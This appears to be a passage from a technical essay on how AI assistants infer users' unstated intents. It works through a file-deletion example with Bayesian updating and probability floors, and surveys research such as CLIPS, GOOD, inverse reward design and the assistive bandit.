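Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of one intent over another by how many times likelier the new evidence is under the first than under the second. Suppose the user asks where the signed versions are, and people with intent B are thirty times as likely to ask this as people with intent A. The question then multiplies the odds of B over A by thirty. But if the model gave B a probability of zero at the start, that probability stays at zero whatever the user does.

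| Probability of B before | Probability of B after | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Delete |
| One in a billion | 3 in 100 million | Delete |
| 0.001 | 0.029 | Ask |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | Ask |

The example model needs less evidence than this to change its decision. It asks once b is above about 0.2%, so evidence twice as likely under intent B is enough. A model that starts at one in a billion would need five independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one in the table. These calculations assume the model knows how likely the evidence is under each intent. If it thinks both kinds of user ask about signed versions equally often, it learns nothing about a user's intent from that question.

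Designers can prevent extreme beliefs with a probability floor. One way is to mix q with an even distribution over the listed intents. With 1% of the weight on the even distribution, the probability of intent B becomes

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.006

The assistant now estimates the value of deleting at once at only 0.395, so it asks. The KL divergence on this request falls from 0.073 to 0.025 nats. Mixing can raise the divergence on any other request by at most about 0.01 nats, because no intent loses more than 1% of its probability.

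The floor leads to needless questions because it keeps the probability of intent B at 0.5% or higher. The assistant therefore asks about every request with these payoffs, however clearly the user has written it. Each unnecessary question lowers the payoff by 0.2. If some of these requests have a hidden intent as common as B and the rest have none, the floor is worthwhile when those with a hidden intent make up at least one in 15. The needless questions arise only when a mistake would be serious. If a backup reduced the loss under intent B to 1, deleting would still look better than asking when the probability of B was 0.006.

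The effect of a floor also depends on how finely the designer divides the intents. If the same 1% is spread evenly over 100 intents, it raises the probability of intent B by only 0.0001, and the assistant deletes everything unless deletion would also be harmful under enough of the other intents. An intent that nobody listed gets no probability. The designer could add "something else" to the list, but would then have to decide how harmful each action might be to someone who wants something unspecified.

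### Methods that track explicit goals

A designer can inspect a system's belief, or set a lower limit on it, only if the system stores it in a usable form. CLIPS, a planner built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, keeps a probability for every goal on a list. On 30 grid puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74 using both the person's instruction and their actions, 0.55 using only the instruction, and 0.31 using only the actions. GPT-4V, a model from 2023, averaged 0.29 on the same puzzles. On 25 household tasks, CLIPS averaged 0.63.

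A hundred people also judged the puzzles from the assistant's point of view. They gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67, and their probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with those from CLIPS. However, a program played the person who needed help, so the experiment does not show how well CLIPS would help someone whose behaviour it had not modelled.

CLIPS can hedge when a request is ambiguous. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and it opens the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want. But it can't yet ask which door they meant. To save computation, it chooses each action as if its uncertainty were about to disappear, so it assigns no value to gaining information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave clarifying questions to later work.

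With the correct behaviour model, CLIPS's uniform prior would give intent B a probability of 11% instead of 3% on the deletion request. The error is on the safe side here. The larger problem is that CLIPS considers every goal on its list, which becomes impractical as the number of goals grows.

GOOD ("Goals for Open-ended Dialogue"), the role-playing method from *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, uses a language model as its behaviour model and builds its list of possible goals during the conversation. One entry on the list is an "Unspecified Goal", for which the language model plays a person without being told what they want. If this entry best explains the user's words, the system looks for new goals. For example, if the only specific goals on the list are cocoa and noodles, "I'd like something refreshing" triggers a search.

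This helps when an unforeseen intent leads someone to write something unexpected. It would not help with the deletion request, because intent A explains the words so well that the system would not start a search. The role-play can also pass on its own errors, such as simulated users' tendency to give more detail than real users do. The system also removes any goal that has ranked last for several rounds, which sets that goal's probability to zero unless the language model proposes it again.

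*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer version on grocery shopping and on a simulated household robot. The language model either chose the most likely goals directly or compared sets of goals in pairs. The baseline used the same language model and was given the whole conversation, but kept no list of goals. People recruited online scored the results.

| Average score from human raters | Groceries | Household robot |
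|---|---|---|
| No list of goals | 65% | 44% |
| GOOD, direct choice | 77% | 62% |
| GOOD, comparison in pairs | 75% | 63% |

Keeping a list clearly helped, although the household runs took about 14 to 17 minutes instead of four. But GPT-4o-mini played all the users, working from 14 written profiles, and other OpenAI models ran the assistant. Real people only rated the outcomes, and real users might be harder for such an assistant to understand.

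Comparing goals in pairs also discards information that an assistant needs when deciding whether to ask. Intent B would usually lose to intent A whether its probability was 3% or 0.1%. Ma and colleagues remove a set of goals once its losses reach a fixed limit, so intent B would probably be removed in either case.

### Planning which questions to ask

People also leave goals unstated because they think those goals will be met anyway. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues describe a tourist who asks for a route to a museum. The tourist also wants to pass through the city centre, but doesn't mention it because every route they know goes that way. The assistant knows about the metro, and a metro route would miss the centre.

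Tulli and colleagues start with a set of maps that the user might have in mind. For each map, their method finds the places that every route must pass through and treats them as possible hidden goals. It then works out which combinations of these goals the assistant can actually achieve. If one plan covers all the remaining possibilities, the assistant follows it without asking anything. Otherwise, the assistant plans its questions to keep the expected number as low as possible. The researchers prove that it should first ask about the places it can't reach at all.

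On grids with 64 squares, the method needed an average of 3.2 questions in three of the four test environments, compared with 11.6 for asking about every possible hidden goal. In the fourth, it did not reduce the number of questions. Planning took about five minutes even on these small grids.

Tulli and colleagues also ran a study with 54 people, who saw two robots ask questions and then watched videos of them doing the task. One robot asked a single targeted question, while the other asked 22 questions in a tour-guide scenario and five in an office. Thirty-seven participants said they would buy the robot that asked one question. The preference was not statistically significant in the office scenario alone.

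The method's guarantee assumes that users always answer correctly. In the study, participants' answers matched the robot's best plan only 68% of the time, and nearly all participants gave an answer that didn't match when asked about loading coffee beans. Tulli and colleagues take this to confirm that people's assumptions differ from the robot's. It also suggests that people may answer badly when asked about unfamiliar details. If users made mistakes that often when approving deletions, by the earlier arithmetic an assistant with the right belief would do better to leave the files alone than to rely on their approval.

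### Treating an instruction as limited evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and others proposed in 2017, infers a designer's true objective from the objective they wrote down. It assumes that the written objective works well in the situations the designer considered, and treats it as weak evidence of what the designer wants in others. In the original simulations, a robot moved through terrain that included lava, which its designer had not considered. The written objective therefore gave no reliable value for lava, so a cautious planner kept the robot away from it.

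Suppose that when a folder held only drafts, a user told the file assistant to delete old reports there every month. A colleague has since moved some final versions into the folder. Under inverse reward design, the instruction is weak evidence of what the user wants done with these new files, so a cautious assistant would keep them or ask. To do this, the assistant needs a description of the files that separates drafts from final versions, and an accurate idea of what the user had in mind. If the final versions had been in the folder all along, and the assistant assumed that the user knew, it would see no reason to doubt the instruction.

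### Helping without inferring rewards

An assistant could also try to help without estimating what people value. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that sees which option a person picks each time, but not how much the person enjoyed it. The robot can replace the person's pick with another option. If the person already knows what they like and picks the best option more often than any other, the robot can repeat their most frequent pick. The expected loss from its early mistakes is then finite, however long the robot keeps choosing.

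This rule can fail when people are still finding out what they like. Someone who has one bad experience with a good option may avoid it afterwards, and a robot that copies their usual choice will never try it again. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can avoid this problem by trying every option occasionally, but less and less often, if the person most often picks whatever has gone best so far. They tested their ideas on simulated people.

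If the assistant pools the choices of all its users, the most frequent choice is to delete everything, so copying it doesn't help users with intent B.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that tries to increase the person's influence over what happens next, called empowerment. The paper tests this approach on synthetic benchmarks and a cooperative cooking game. The same idea suggests a third option for the file assistant, moving the reports to a bin from which the user can restore them. Suppose this is worth 0.95 to a user with intent A, who gets the disk space back a little later, and 0 to a user with intent B, who has to restore the finals.

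| Action | Expected value under q | Expected value under p |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything at once | 0.899 | −2.03 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Move everything to the bin | 0.949 | 0.922 |

Moving the files is the best action under both beliefs, and for any probability of intent B between about 0.05% and 16%, so the assistant doesn't need an accurate belief to choose it. Some actions have no reversible version, since nobody can reliably recall an email or a payment.

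The bin also helps only if users look in it before it empties. If a fifth of the people with intent B never do, and permanently lose the finals, moving the files is worth 0.32 under p and asking is better. The example model would estimate the value of moving the files at 0.929 and still move them.
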